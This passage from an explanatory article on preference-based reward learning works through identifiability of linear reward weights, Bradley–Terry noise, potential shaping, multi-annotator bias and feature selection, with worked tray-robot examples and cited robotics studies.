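A further experiment added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random exit. This separates regret from a third quantity, the change in expected return, which adds the segment's reward to the improvement in V and so gives credit for luck. The researchers tried to steer people towards judging by the change in expected return by asking which path they would prefer to start with, but the answers moved significantly towards regret instead. The wording of the question therefore affects people's answers, but its effect is hard to predict.

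These results support giving participants careful instructions, but they do not show that people sum rewards unprompted. Outside such an experiment, nobody gives people a list of reward values to add up.

### Steps that count for more than others

People may also remember a run by a few decisive moments. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build this idea into the score by comparing each step with an expert demonstration. For step t, their program finds the most similar state and action in the demonstration and records the distance d_t. The step's importance is

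c_t = exp(−d_t/T) / Σ exp(−d_k/T),

where the sum runs over all steps k of the segment and T is a constant. The segment's score is Σc_t r(s_t,a_t), and the rest of the Bradley–Terry model stays as it was. With T = 0.7 and three steps at distances 0, 1 and 2, the importances are about 0.77, 0.18 and 0.04. As T grows they approach one third each, which restores the usual equal treatment.

Gao and colleagues learn r with a neural network, but the same scheme works with a linear reward. The score becomes w·Σc_tφ(s_t,a_t), which is still linear in w. The trajectory features are no longer additive, because the denominator makes each step's importance depend on all the other steps.

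In simulated robot-arm tasks with 200 comparisons and one demonstration, the method raised the success rate from 2 to 41 per cent for closing a box and from 23 to 75 per cent for a sweeping task. The gain was small where equal weighting already worked well, as in opening a drawer. The equal-weight learner had no demonstration, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information.

With 200 human answers per task, the method succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts at the box and 70 per cent at a second sweeping task. Preference Transformer, which learns step weights from the comparisons themselves, reached 19 and 39 per cent. An equal-weight learner that also received artificial comparisons between expert and ordinary trajectories reached 2 and 40 per cent. The test shows that unequal weights can help a robot learn. It is indirect evidence about human judgement, because the method bases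 importance on resemblance to an expert and the test did not measure which moments people attended to.

Gao and colleagues blame the Bradley–Terry model for the nearly flat step rewards that equal weighting produced. They argue that training stops pushing the two segments' scores apart once the preferred segment scores higher, but the push only weakens gradually. It is proportional to σ(−gap), where the gap is the preferred segment's score minus the other's. This factor falls from 0.5 at a gap of zero to 0.27 at a gap of 1, and drops below 0.01 only at a gap of about 5. Comparing two totals also gives little information about which steps contributed to them, whatever function relates the totals to the person's choice.

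### Errors and the size of the gap

With w = (1, −1), trajectory B of the tray example scores 1 higher than A, and the model predicts that people will pick A 27 per cent of the time. If two other runs both stay clear of people and one gets a metre farther, the gap is again 1, so the predicted error rate is also 27 per cent. But almost nobody would pick the shorter run, which covers less distance and is no better in any other respect. Comparing A and B is harder because it requires weighing metres against discomfort. Replacing σ with another curve does not fix this, because any function of the gap alone predicts the same error rate for both pairs.

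The logistic curve also implies that if A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time, A must beat C 88 per cent of the time, because the two score gaps of 1 add up to 2. An experimenter could check this by repeating the three comparisons many times.

The delivery experiments largely do not test this assumption, because they used the same logistic curve for summed reward and for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated their analysis with error-free versions of the models, which assume that people always choose the better segment. The same interventions had significant effects in the experiments without random transitions. Their main findings therefore do not depend on the logistic curve, but this does not establish how people make errors.

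### Cycles and incomparable options

Suppose trajectories A, B and C are rated (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) for speed, smoothness and how far they stay from people. A person who picks whichever is better in more respects will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No score, linear or not, can reproduce this cycle, because A's score would have to exceed itself. The Bradley–Terry model allows for errors in people's choices, but it cannot reproduce the cycle either, because it gives a trajectory more than a 50 per cent chance of being preferred only when its score is higher. How often people answer in cycles is an empirical question.

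Using a single score also assumes that any two trajectories can be compared. Someone may be unable to choose between a fast run that passes close to people and a slow one that avoids them. If the two runs had equal scores, making the fast one a few centimetres longer would break the tie. But the person may remain just as undecided, which suggests that two of their aims conflict, rather than that the runs are equally good.

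Learning systems commonly discard such answers, and Knox and colleagues excluded "can't tell" from their data. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat them as information. Their model gives every trajectory several linear scores, one per objective, each with its own weights. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the differences between the trajectories' scores. Each possible answer has a probability proportional to the exponential of a number:

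- first trajectory better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- second trajectory better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

The constants α, β and γ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers. When α = 0.1, β = 0 and γ = 1, the person picks the first trajectory with probability 0.90 if it leads by 3 on both objectives. If it leads by 3 on one and trails by 3 on the other, the person answers "incomparable" with probability 0.96. In this second case, a single score that added the objectives would give both trajectories the same value, as it would if they were identical.

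This extra expressiveness makes fitting harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly for very large differences has a convex loss in those differences. Standard optimisation may therefore stop at a solution that is only locally best. The designer must also know the number of objectives in advance. Fitting to comparisons recovers the sum of the objectives' scores more reliably than each individual score.

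### Answers from several people

A group's preferences may not fit a linear score even if each member's do. For example, the cycle above arises again if three people vote on every pair and each cares about only one of the three ratings, a different one for each person.

Problems can arise even with only two weight vectors. Suppose two thirds of the answers about the tray robot come from hurried people with weights (1, −0.5), one third come from cautious people with weights (0.5, −2), and everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

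| Extra metres and extra close steps | Hurried people choose the longer run | Cautious people choose it | Pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| (4, 4) | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.59 |

The pooled majority rejects the longer run in the first row and chooses it in the second. But the second feature difference is four times the first, so w·ΔΦ has the same sign in both rows for any single w. The majority flips because the cautious people's stronger preferences strongly affect the pooled result when the feature differences are small. When the differences are large, everybody almost certainly chooses the run they prefer, so the larger group determines the majority.

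If the groups were equal in size, the pooled majority would follow one linear score, with weights equal to the sum of the two vectors, but the probabilities would not fit a Bradley–Terry model. The longer run would win 40 per cent of answers in the first case and 44 per cent in the second, whereas a model that matched the first figure would predict 17 per cent in the second case.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study how much such differences can worsen a learner's performance on one ideal score. Each of M sources, which may be people or programs, has its own score and compares the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Over K rounds, a source's answer probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by at most ω in total. Their algorithm gives less weight to rounds when its estimates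 are uncertain, and its regret grows roughly as √(K/M) + ω. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

They also prove that a standard learner can do much worse if it pools all answers and treats them as unbiased. In their counterexample, its regret is at least on the order of ω√K or K, whichever is smaller. With 10,000 rounds, four sources and ω = 10, that is 1,000 compared with 60, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Adding annotators averages out random mistakes but does not remove a bias they share.

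The guarantee is useful only if ω is small compared with K. If a cautious annotator's probabilities differ from the ideal ones by 0.2 in every round, ω reaches 2,000 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing in proportion to K. The framework is therefore a poor fit for lasting differences in values. It also assumes one ideal score and treats departures from it as errors. For the hurried and cautious people, somebody would first have to decide whose weights define that score.

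## What comparisons reveal about the weights

A learner may be unable to recover the weights from comparisons even if one person's preferences fit a linear trajectory score exactly, the Bradley–Terry model describes their errors, and they will answer any question as often as the learner likes. Each answer depends on w only through w·ΔΦ, a single number for each compared pair. If two weight vectors give the same number for every pair, they predict the same answers with the same probabilities, so more answers about those pairs cannot separate them. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would fix it uniquely, and the weights are often not identifiable from comparisons.

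If two weight vectors predict the same answers, their difference v satisfies v·ΔΦ = 0 for every compared pair. One d-by-d matrix, the difference covariance, contains all such directions:

Σ = average of ΔΦ ΔΦᵀ over the compared pairs.

For any v, vᵀΣv is the average of (v·ΔΦ)², so it is zero only if v·ΔΦ is zero for every pair. The invisible directions are therefore the vectors with Σv = 0, the null space of Σ. Σ depends on the pairs but not on the answers, so a designer can compute its null space before asking any questions. Merker and colleagues build on methods that detect such gaps from patterns in the teaching data, and use later questions to direct the person's attention to the features involved.

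In the simplest case, comparisons cannot determine a feature's weight because the feature never differs within a pair. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives the example of two options with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature cancels in the difference between their scores, so its weight could be 5 or −5 without changing the probability of any answer.

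### A cost for every step

Suppose the tray robot has a third feature, with weight c, that counts the steps in a run. Every run has four steps, so this feature adds 4c to both scores in every pair and cancels out. The person's answers are therefore the same whether they prefer shorter or longer runs. This does no harm as long as every run lasts four steps, because all policies receive the same 4c.

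The third weight, c, matters if the robot can stop early and collect no features afterwards. If it stops after its first step, its trajectory features are (1, 0, 1), while those of trajectory B are (3, 0, 4). With weights (1, −1, c), B scores 2 + 3c more than stopping. The robot should continue if c = −0.5, since B then scores 0.5 more, but stop if c = −1, since B then scores 1 less. The better choice changes at c = −2/3, and no number of comparisons between four-step trajectories can show whether the person's weight is above or below that value. A learner that leaves c at zero for lack of evidence will always continue.

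The learner can estimate c from a different comparison. Once the first two weights are known, it can offer the person a choice between B and the run that stops. The person picks B with probability σ(2 + 3c), so the learner can calculate c from how often the person picks B.

### When progress always means passing people

Even when two features differ between runs, comparisons cannot fully determine their weights if the differences always have the same ratio. Suppose that in every compared pair, the longer run gains some number of metres and spends twice that number of extra steps near a person, as A does compared with B. All feature differences are then proportional to (1, 2). The weights (1, −1) and (−1, 0) both give w·(1, 2) = −1, so they fit the answers equally well.

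| Extra metres and extra close steps | Longer run wins under (1, −1) | Longer run wins under (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| (2, 4) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 |

With the first weights, the person likes progress and dislikes having the robot close. With the second, they don't mind the robot being close but dislike progress, so a robot that planned with these weights would stay at the door. Every other vector on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = −1 also fits. The line runs in the direction (2, −1), which spans the null space of Σ here.

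The question in the last row of the table would distinguish the two weight vectors. If two runs both stay clear of people and one gets a metre farther, the vectors predict opposite majorities. In real data, features are more often nearly proportional than exactly proportional. Unlimited answers would then distinguish the weight vectors, but a small sample may badly mislead the learner.

### Ranking policies without knowing the weights

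To choose between two policies, the learner needs only the sign of the difference between their scores. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be their mean features. The answers settle the ranking if μ₁ − μ₂ lies in the span of the compared differences, that is, if there are numbers c₁, …, c_n such that

μ₁ − μ₂ = c₁ΔΦ₁ + … + c_nΔΦ_n.

To prove this, take the dot product of both sides with w:

w·(μ₁ − μ₂) = c₁(w·ΔΦ₁) + … + c_n(w·ΔΦ_n).

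Under the Bradley–Terry model, repeated answers to question i give the probability σ(w·ΔΦ_i), and inverting σ gives w·ΔΦ_i. The right-hand side has no other unknowns, so these values determine the gap between the two policies.

The condition is also necessary if nothing else is known about w. If μ₁ − μ₂ lies outside the span, some vector v is orthogonal to every compared difference but not to μ₁ − μ₂. The weights w + tv then fit the answers for every number t, and choosing t can make the gap any real number.

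For example, the mean features of the policy that mixes A and B equally differ from B's by (0.5, 1), which is half of (1, 2). Under both weight vectors in the table, the mixed policy scores 0.5 lower than B, even though the vectors weight the features differently.

The criterion extends to every policy in an environment. Two policies face the same starting states, so the difference in their mean features is an average of feature differences between trajectories with a common start. If the feature differences of the compared pairs span all such differences, the answers determine the best policy, even if part of w remains unknown. This takes at most d pairs if the designer picks them well and the person answers each one many times.

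Assumptions about w can take the place of missing data outside the span. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which scores trajectories by how well they serve values such as efficiency and sustainability, does not allow negative weights on those values. For the tray robot, a designer might assume that people like progress, dislike close steps, and give neither a weight above 2 in absolute value. These assumptions leave only the part of the line w₁ + 2w₂ = −1 where w₁ is between 0 and 2. A metre gained without passing anybody then cannot lower the score, but how much it raises the score, if at all, remains uncertain.

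Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the estimate with the smallest worst-case error. Here that is w₁ = 1, with an error of at most 1. They object that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and don't indicate how wrong it might be. Their approach gives a worst-case error, but this can be too large to be useful, and the only remedy then is to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

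### A change of room

A learned score that ranks policies correctly in one environment can fail in another. Suppose the robot learned in a crowded room where every extra metre brought two extra close steps. A new room has an empty aisle, which makes a run with features (4, 0) possible. This run differs from B by (1, 0), which is outside the old span, and the two weight vectors in the table rank the two runs differently. Allowing the robot to stop early causes the same problem for the weight of a step. If a new layout produces only differences within the old span, the problem does not arise, because all the weight vectors that fitted the old answers rank the new policies the same way.

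Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, state a theorem for linear rewards and error-free feedback. If a second environment adds feature differences outside the span of those in the first, some wrong weight vector fits all possible feedback from the first but conflicts with feedback from the second. Demonstrations leave similar ambiguity, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work that reduced it by combining several environments.

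Larian and colleagues tested a remedy on 50 layouts of a grid world with lava. The true weights were −1 for distance to the goal, −8 for standing on lava, −2 for standing next to it and −0.05 for each step. Their program first picks layouts that expose new feature differences and then picks questions within them. On ten held-out layouts, the resulting policies had almost no loss, while policies learned from the same number of questions spread evenly over the layouts had a clear loss. Randomly drawn pairs of trajectories rarely differed in contact with lava, so they gave little information about the largest weight. The program assumes a teacher who already knows the true weights, so the result shows how much well-chosen questions could achieve, but not how a learner without that knowledge would find them.

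### The scale of the weights

Some people answer more consistently than others. A common way to allow for this is to multiply the score gap by a number β > 0, so that

P(τ₁ beats τ₂) = σ(βw·ΔΦ).

Errors become rarer as β increases, but the predicted answers depend on β and w only through their product, βw. Weights of (1, −1) with β = 2 predict the same answers as weights of (2, −2) with β = 1, so no data of this kind can separate the size of the weights from the level of noise. Zhu and colleagues note that practitioners may include such a parameter, and set it to 1 in their analysis. With β fixed at 1, the fitted weights are in units of noise.

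Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies. The scale does matter when the learned score is combined with a term that was not learned from the comparisons. If a designer subtracts a fixed penalty for battery use, that penalty may dominate the score or hardly affect it, depending on β. Comparing weights between people is also risky. If one person's fitted weights are twice another's, the first person may care twice as much or may just have answered more carefully.

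### Answers without errors

A person who never errs reveals less about the weights than one who sometimes does, because their answers don't depend on the size of the difference between two returns. Lazzati and Metelli point out that a known Bradley–Terry probability gives an equation for this difference, whereas an error-free preference gives only an inequality.

For example, suppose a person who never errs prefers B to A, prefers an extra metre when nobody is near, and accepts one extra close step in return for three extra metres. The three answers give

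w₁ + 2w₂ < 0, w₁ > 0 and 3w₁ + w₂ > 0.

With w₁ set to 1, the penalty for a close step can be anything between 0.5 and 3. Each inequality restricts the weights to one side of a plane through the origin. Together the inequalities leave a cone, because any positive multiple of acceptable weights is also acceptable. If the person errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the first two questions would be enough to determine the weights. For example, if they pick the longer run 27 per cent of the time in the first question and 73 per cent in the second, the two gaps are −1 and 1, so w = (1, −1).

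*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses inequalities in this way. Each answer narrows the region of acceptable weights, and the method returns the remaining region instead of a single vector. The region can become very narrow if the questions cover many different trade-offs, but a single mistaken answer can exclude the true weights.

The width of the cone matters when outcomes are random, because a complete ranking of the trajectories doesn't determine which policy is better. Suppose one policy always produces B, with features (3, 0), while another is equally likely to produce A, with features (4, 2), or a trajectory with features (4, 0). Every weight vector in the cone ranks the (4, 0) trajectory first, B second and A last. But the second policy's mean features are (4, 1), so its expected score exceeds the first's by 1 minus the penalty for a close step. With a penalty of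 0.75, the second policy scores 0.25 higher, and with a penalty of 2 it scores 1 lower.

The span criterion therefore needs a stricter form for error-free answers. If each compared difference is written as winner minus loser, the answers guarantee that policy 1 scores at least as high as policy 2 only if μ₁ − μ₂ is a sum of nonnegative multiples of these differences. This follows from Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities.

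The sizes inferred from noisy answers can be trusted only as far as the assumed shape of the noise. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets a person attend more closely to some pairs than to others and lean towards one option by default. With suitable defaults, any rewards can then fit any set of answer probabilities. If the defaults are zero but attention can still differ between pairs, the only constraint is that the majority's choice in each pair must have the higher reward, so the learner again knows only that the weights lie in a cone.

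Even error-free comparisons can reveal more about the weights than demonstrations, given enough of them. In a small grid world, Larian and colleagues found that five demonstrations narrowed the possible weights more than five comparisons did, because one demonstration ranks the behaviour shown above every alternative from the same start. With unlimited examples, comparisons narrowed the weights more, because they also rank trajectories that no expert would demonstrate.

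### General rewards and potential shaping

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) study what unlimited comparisons reveal about a reward that need not be linear in any features and may assign a separate number to each combination of state, action and next state. They assume finitely many states, infinitely long runs and a discount factor γ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. They treat β as known, so noisy answers determine the reward's scale.

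The strongest result concerns trajectory fragments, which are pieces of a run of any length that begin in any state. If a person compares all possible fragments and errs according to the Bradley–Terry model, the answers determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The proof compares a one-step fragment with reward R to a fragment of no steps, which has a return of zero. The one-step fragment wins with probability σ(βR), which determines R.

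Full trajectories from the task's initial states reveal less. The rewards of transitions that no run can reach stay open, as one would expect. The other gap is potential shaping. Choose any number p(s) for each state and add γp(s′) − p(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory the additions telescope:

[γp(s₁) − p(s₀)] + γ[γp(s₂) − p(s₁)] + γ²[γp(s₃) − p(s₂)] + … = −p(s₀).

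The intermediate terms cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential p has the same value k at all initial states, every return falls by k, so no comparison changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with noisy answers determine the reward function except for shaping of this kind and the rewards of unreachable transitions.

They leave linear features to future work, but the translation into weights is short. In the table, v is a direction in which w could change without changing the answers.

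| What the person compares | Errors | Left open in a general reward | Left open in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fragments | Bradley–Terry | Impossible transitions | Any v with v·φ(s,a) = 0 at every possible step |
| Full trajectories | Bradley–Terry | Shaping, unreachable transitions | Any v with the same v·Φ(τ) for all trajectories |
| All fragments | None | Scale, impossible transitions, sometimes more | As in the first row, plus scale and sometimes a wider cone |
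| Full trajectories | None | At least scale, shaping and unreachable transitions | As in the second row, plus scale and possibly a wider cone |

When a person compares trajectory fragments without error, how much the comparisons reveal about the reward depends on the environment. In some environments, the ranking of the fragments determines the reward up to scale, while in others the ranking stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero. If the person instead chooses without error between gambles over full trajectories, the choices determine the reward except for scale, shaping and unreachable transitions, because they reveal relative sizes as well as order.

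The first row depends on comparisons between one step of behaviour and none, which few experimenters would ask for. If all fragments have the same length, adding a constant to every step reward changes no comparison, so the comparisons again cannot reveal the per-step penalty. Skalse and colleagues name limits on fragment length as an open problem. Drago and colleagues note that reward is more identifiable under the regret model than under the summed-reward model. When a person judges segments by regret, two segments of equal length can reveal the per-step penalty, because it also changes the value of the states where the segments end.

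In the tray example, progress is a shaping term. Let p(s) be the number of metres the robot has covered. Without discounting, the changes in p over a run add up to its final value minus its initial value. If every run must end on the far side, total progress is always 4 metres, and comparisons cannot identify its weight. The weight could be detected earlier only because B ended a metre short. The per-step penalty works the same way, with p equal to c times the number of steps taken so far.

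Shaping does no harm in the environment where the comparisons were made, since it changes all policies' scores by the same amount. According to Skalse and colleagues, it also preserves the best policies in every other environment. That guarantee assumes that the term that shaping adds depends on the actual next state. A reward w·φ(s,a) depends only on the state and the action, so it can match that term only while each action taken in a given state still leads to the same next state.

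Suppose the step feature measures the metres the robot's controller commands, not the distance covered. On a dry floor the two are equal, and the feature totals 4 in every run that reaches the far side. In a new room, the short route crosses a slippery patch and takes 6 commanded metres, while the dry route still takes 4. A leftover weight of +1, which no comparison on the dry floor could detect, adds 2 more to the slippery route's score than to the dry route's.

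Using few features reduces these gaps. A telescoping term stays hidden only if it equals a weighted sum of the features, and a short list of features may have no such sum. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a similar point about demonstrations, where fewer features make the reward easier to identify. But if the list omits something people care about, unlimited data can still single out one weight vector that is wrong.

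### Choosing one vector among many

When many weight vectors fit the comparisons, software still has to return one. Statisticians have dealt with this problem since the early years of the Bradley–Terry model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the study of the model's identifiability to Ford in 1957 and the use of linear features to Springall in 1973.

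Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero and limit the length of the weight vector. The first condition is natural when each option has its own feature and the weights are the options' scores, because raising all scores by the same amount changes no comparison. The vector (1, 1, …, 1) is then always in the null space of Σ, and requiring a sum of zero removes exactly that freedom. No other ambiguity remains if the comparisons connect all the options, directly or through others. If people compare only A with B and C with D, their answers don't determine how the scores of A and B relate to those of C and D.

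For general features, the same condition restricts what the person's preferences can be. With two features, it forces the weights to be (c, −c), so one close step must exactly cancel one metre. No choice of c matches a person with weights (1, −0.5).

The condition also depends on units. When all differences are proportional to (1, 2), it selects (1, −1) from the line of possible weights, which looks sensible. If the designer gives the same answers but records progress in centimetres, the same pair has the difference (100, 2). With weights (c, −c), the equation 100c − 2c = −1 then gives c ≈ −0.01, so progress is bad and close steps are slightly good.

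It is also common to add a small penalty on the length of w, which selects the shortest vector that fits. In metres, this vector is (−0.2, −0.4), which also makes progress undesirable. The penalty makes the solution unique but adds no evidence about the person. If the null space matters for the policies being considered, a better remedy is a new kind of comparison or an explicit assumption, such as a known sign.

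Conventions that fix only the scale are safer. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the weights (2, 1) as equivalent to (2/3, 1/3), which sum to one. Dividing the weights by the vector's length also fixes the scale, and it allows negative weights. With the scale fixed, however, the learner must also estimate β. If it shortens (1, −1) to (0.71, −0.71) and keeps β at 1, the predicted share of answers for B over A falls from 73 to 67 per cent. Restoring the share to 73 per cent requires a β of about 1.41.

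## Choosing the features

Someone has to choose the features before a learner can fit their weights. This is still necessary if a Gaussian process or a decision tree replaces the weighted sum, because those models need inputs too.

The features must be able to express the person's preference, meaning that some choice of weights ranks the trajectories as the person does. Each feature must also differ within some of the compared pairs, since otherwise its weight lies in the null space of Σ. The robot must be able to measure each feature too. The person may care about how annoyed a bystander is, but the tray robot can measure only distance. The list should also be short. An extra feature never reduces what the score can express, but it adds a weight to learn from the person's answers, and it may correlate by chance with something the person likes.

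A feature's form matters as well as what it measures, because a weight can only make more of a feature better or worse. If the person prefers a particular value, the feature itself must peak at that value. For a simulated car's speed v, *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) uses the feature −(v − 1)², which is highest at v = 1. If the feature were v itself, the best speed would always be the highest or the lowest possible.

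### Units, ranges and length

A weight depends on its feature's units, so its size indicates little about the feature's importance until one multiplies it by how much the feature varies. For example, if w = (1, −1) and the compared runs differ by at most one metre and by up to four close steps, the close steps can change the score four times as much as the metres, even though the two weights are equal in size. Katz and colleagues scaled their hand-coded features so that none exceeds 1 in size when averaged over a trajectory, which makes the weights easier to compare.

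Features on very different scales are hard to weight by hand. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked reinforcement-learning practitioners to weight the eight reward features of Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft must touch down between two flags. Five participants, who saw only the total scores their weights gave to example runs, changed the weights 50 times on average. Policies trained on their final weights landed on the pad in 20 per cent of attempts. A linear reward fitted with the usual logistic loss to 148 human comparisons reached 50 per cent. The game's own weights reached 100 per cent with the same features, so the failures came from the weights.

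When features are sums over steps, the number of steps in a run affects the score. If the tray robot records its position twice as often, the same walk past a bystander contains twice as many close steps, so their weight has to halve to keep the score unchanged. A small error in the step reward also adds up in the score as the number of steps grows.

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) learned a distribution over weights for the Atari game Beam Rider and used it to predict the scores of several policies. A policy that never did anything got a mean prediction of 102.5, while the best of four trained policies got 57.6. The idle policy's real game score was zero. It got the higher predicted total because its runs lasted 99,994 steps, against about 2,965 for the trained policy, even though it averaged only 0.001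 per step compared with the trained policy's 0.019.

Dividing each sum by the number of steps removes this advantage but lets a robot reduce the penalty for its mistakes by adding unnecessary steps afterwards. For example, two close steps lower the score half as much in a run of eight steps as in a run of four. If all runs have the same length, sums and averages differ only in scale.

### A missing feature

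Omitting a feature can distort the weights of the others. Suppose the person gives progress a weight of 1 per metre and spilled drinks a weight of −4 per spill, but the robot doesn't record spills. If the compared runs have one extra spill for every two extra metres, each extra metre changes the person's score by 1 − 4/2 = −1. The learner then gives progress a weight of −1, and more answers about such runs only reinforce this weight. The robot would avoid moving forward even with an empty tray.

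In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of failure in simulated robot tasks. They trained an expert policy on a known true reward and mixed in random actions to produce trajectories of varying quality. They then used the true reward to label pairs of trajectories, and trained a neural network on these labels to assign a reward to each step. Finally, they trained a new policy on the network's rewards for a million steps.

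In one task, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. A policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in 97.3 per cent of attempts when the reward network could observe everything the true reward depended on. When Tien and colleagues withheld information about the food particles, success fell to 4.0 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded in 99.0 per cent of attempts. The robot could therefore act well without this information, but the reward network needed it to learn what the person wanted.

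An itch-scratching task shows that the relevant measurements are not always enough. The true reward requires contact at a new spot with limited force. The network had the positions and forces needed to compute this, but it still failed with more comparisons, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. Adding a single feature that indicated whether the robot had just scratched successfully improved performance sharply.

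### An irrelevant feature that looks relevant

A feature the person doesn't care about can still get a weight if it correlates with one they do care about. In their main experiment, Tien and colleagues gave the network all the relevant information along with irrelevant measurements such as joint angles. They used 52,326 comparisons, every possible pair among 324 trajectories, and tested accuracy on pairs from 60 other trajectories.

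| Task | Unseen pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward in the reaching task favoured an arm that folded up and spun very fast. Angular velocity did not affect the true reward, but the two had a slight positive correlation in the training data. The learned reward was far higher for the spinning arm than for the policy that reached the target, so policy training was not at fault.

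These were neural networks, so the figures don't carry over directly to linear scores, but the same mechanism can affect a weighted sum. Suppose an arm's speed ranges from 0 to 2 in the compared runs and has a mistaken weight of 0.1. It adds at most 0.2 to the reward for a step, which may hardly change how those runs rank. But a policy that spins the arm at a speed of 50 gets 5 per step from this term. A linear score has no built-in limit, so the policy gains more the further it moves from the data.

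Removing the irrelevant features greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, where the main problem was a relevant feature in the wrong form. The network had learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller distance. In most training runs, the spoon approached from the front, where the two agree. As a result, the trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. A designer can remove this error by supplying the absolute distance.

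Adding more comparisons of the same kind did not reliably fix the problem. As the number of comparisons increased from 780 to 52,326, the success rate rose from 5.7 to 60.3 per cent on the feeding task but only from 4.0 to 10.0 per cent on the reaching task.

Sometimes two features are perfectly correlated. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a person who always prefers picking up a large red box to a small blue one. The person's answers fit a preference for size or for colour equally well. Comparing a large blue box with a small red one would distinguish the two, but the designer must know to ask for that comparison.

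Hwang and colleagues instead ask for a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". Their score is the dot product of a trajectory's features with a vector that a language model computes from the task description. This vector stays fixed, and training adjusts the features. The language model also turns the reason into a vector ψ, and the program splits the trajectory's features Φ into a part along ψ,

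(Φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ,

and a remainder. Training pushes the part along ψ to account for the choice. In one version, it also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both trajectories' scores. When the researchers reversed the colours in a simulated task, or otherwise changed the test conditions, the method ranked pairs up to 1.5 times as accurately as methods it was compared with. It depends on the stated reason being the real one.

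### A redundant feature

Two features that always rise and fall together, such as distance covered and wheel rotations, cause a milder problem. The second feature doesn't let the score express anything new, and the preference data can't determine how to divide the weight between the two. This makes the rankings worse only when the features stop moving together, for example when a wheel slips. An active learner may also waste questions trying to tell the features apart.

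### Adding a learned feature to hand-coded ones

Katz and colleagues started with four hand-coded features that measure a car's lane keeping, speed, heading and distance from another car. They then added a fifth, which a small neural network computes from the car's position, heading, speed and distance to the other car. The score is still a weighted sum, now of five features, but the learner fits the weights and the fifth feature together, so the procedure is no longer plain logistic regression.

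Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions, 70 for training the network and 30 for selecting among trained versions. They then all answered the same 75 test questions. The extra feature raised the share of correctly predicted answers by 2 to 21 per cent for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose answers the four hand-coded features already predicted best. The gains were largest for drivers whose answers those four features had predicted poorly, which suggests that the network supplied something the designers had left out.

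Adding the fifth feature also made the planned driving visibly different between drivers. With only the four hand-coded features, the best trajectories were almost identical for nearly all of them. But the new feature made the weights harder to interpret. For one driver, it rewarded driving straight, staying on the road and keeping away from the other car, all of which the hand-coded features already covered. For some others, it favoured turning right, and the weight on the hand-coded heading feature cancelled this tendency. That weight on its own is therefore a misleading measure of how much the driver cares about heading.

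Katz and colleagues also tried more than one learned feature, but found that the additional ones were redundant and did not significantly improve accuracy. With 70 training answers per person, it is hard to know whether one learned feature was enough for driving or whether there was too little data to learn more.

### Learning the features first

A learner can avoid this joint fitting by learning the features from other data, freezing them, and then fitting only the weights. Brown and colleagues did this in their Bayesian REX method. They trained a network on recordings of Atari games to compress each screen into 64 numbers, which then served as the step features. They trained the network to use these numbers to infer which action the player had taken, predict the next state, estimate the time between two moments and reconstruct the image. They also trained it to rank the recorded runs correctly.

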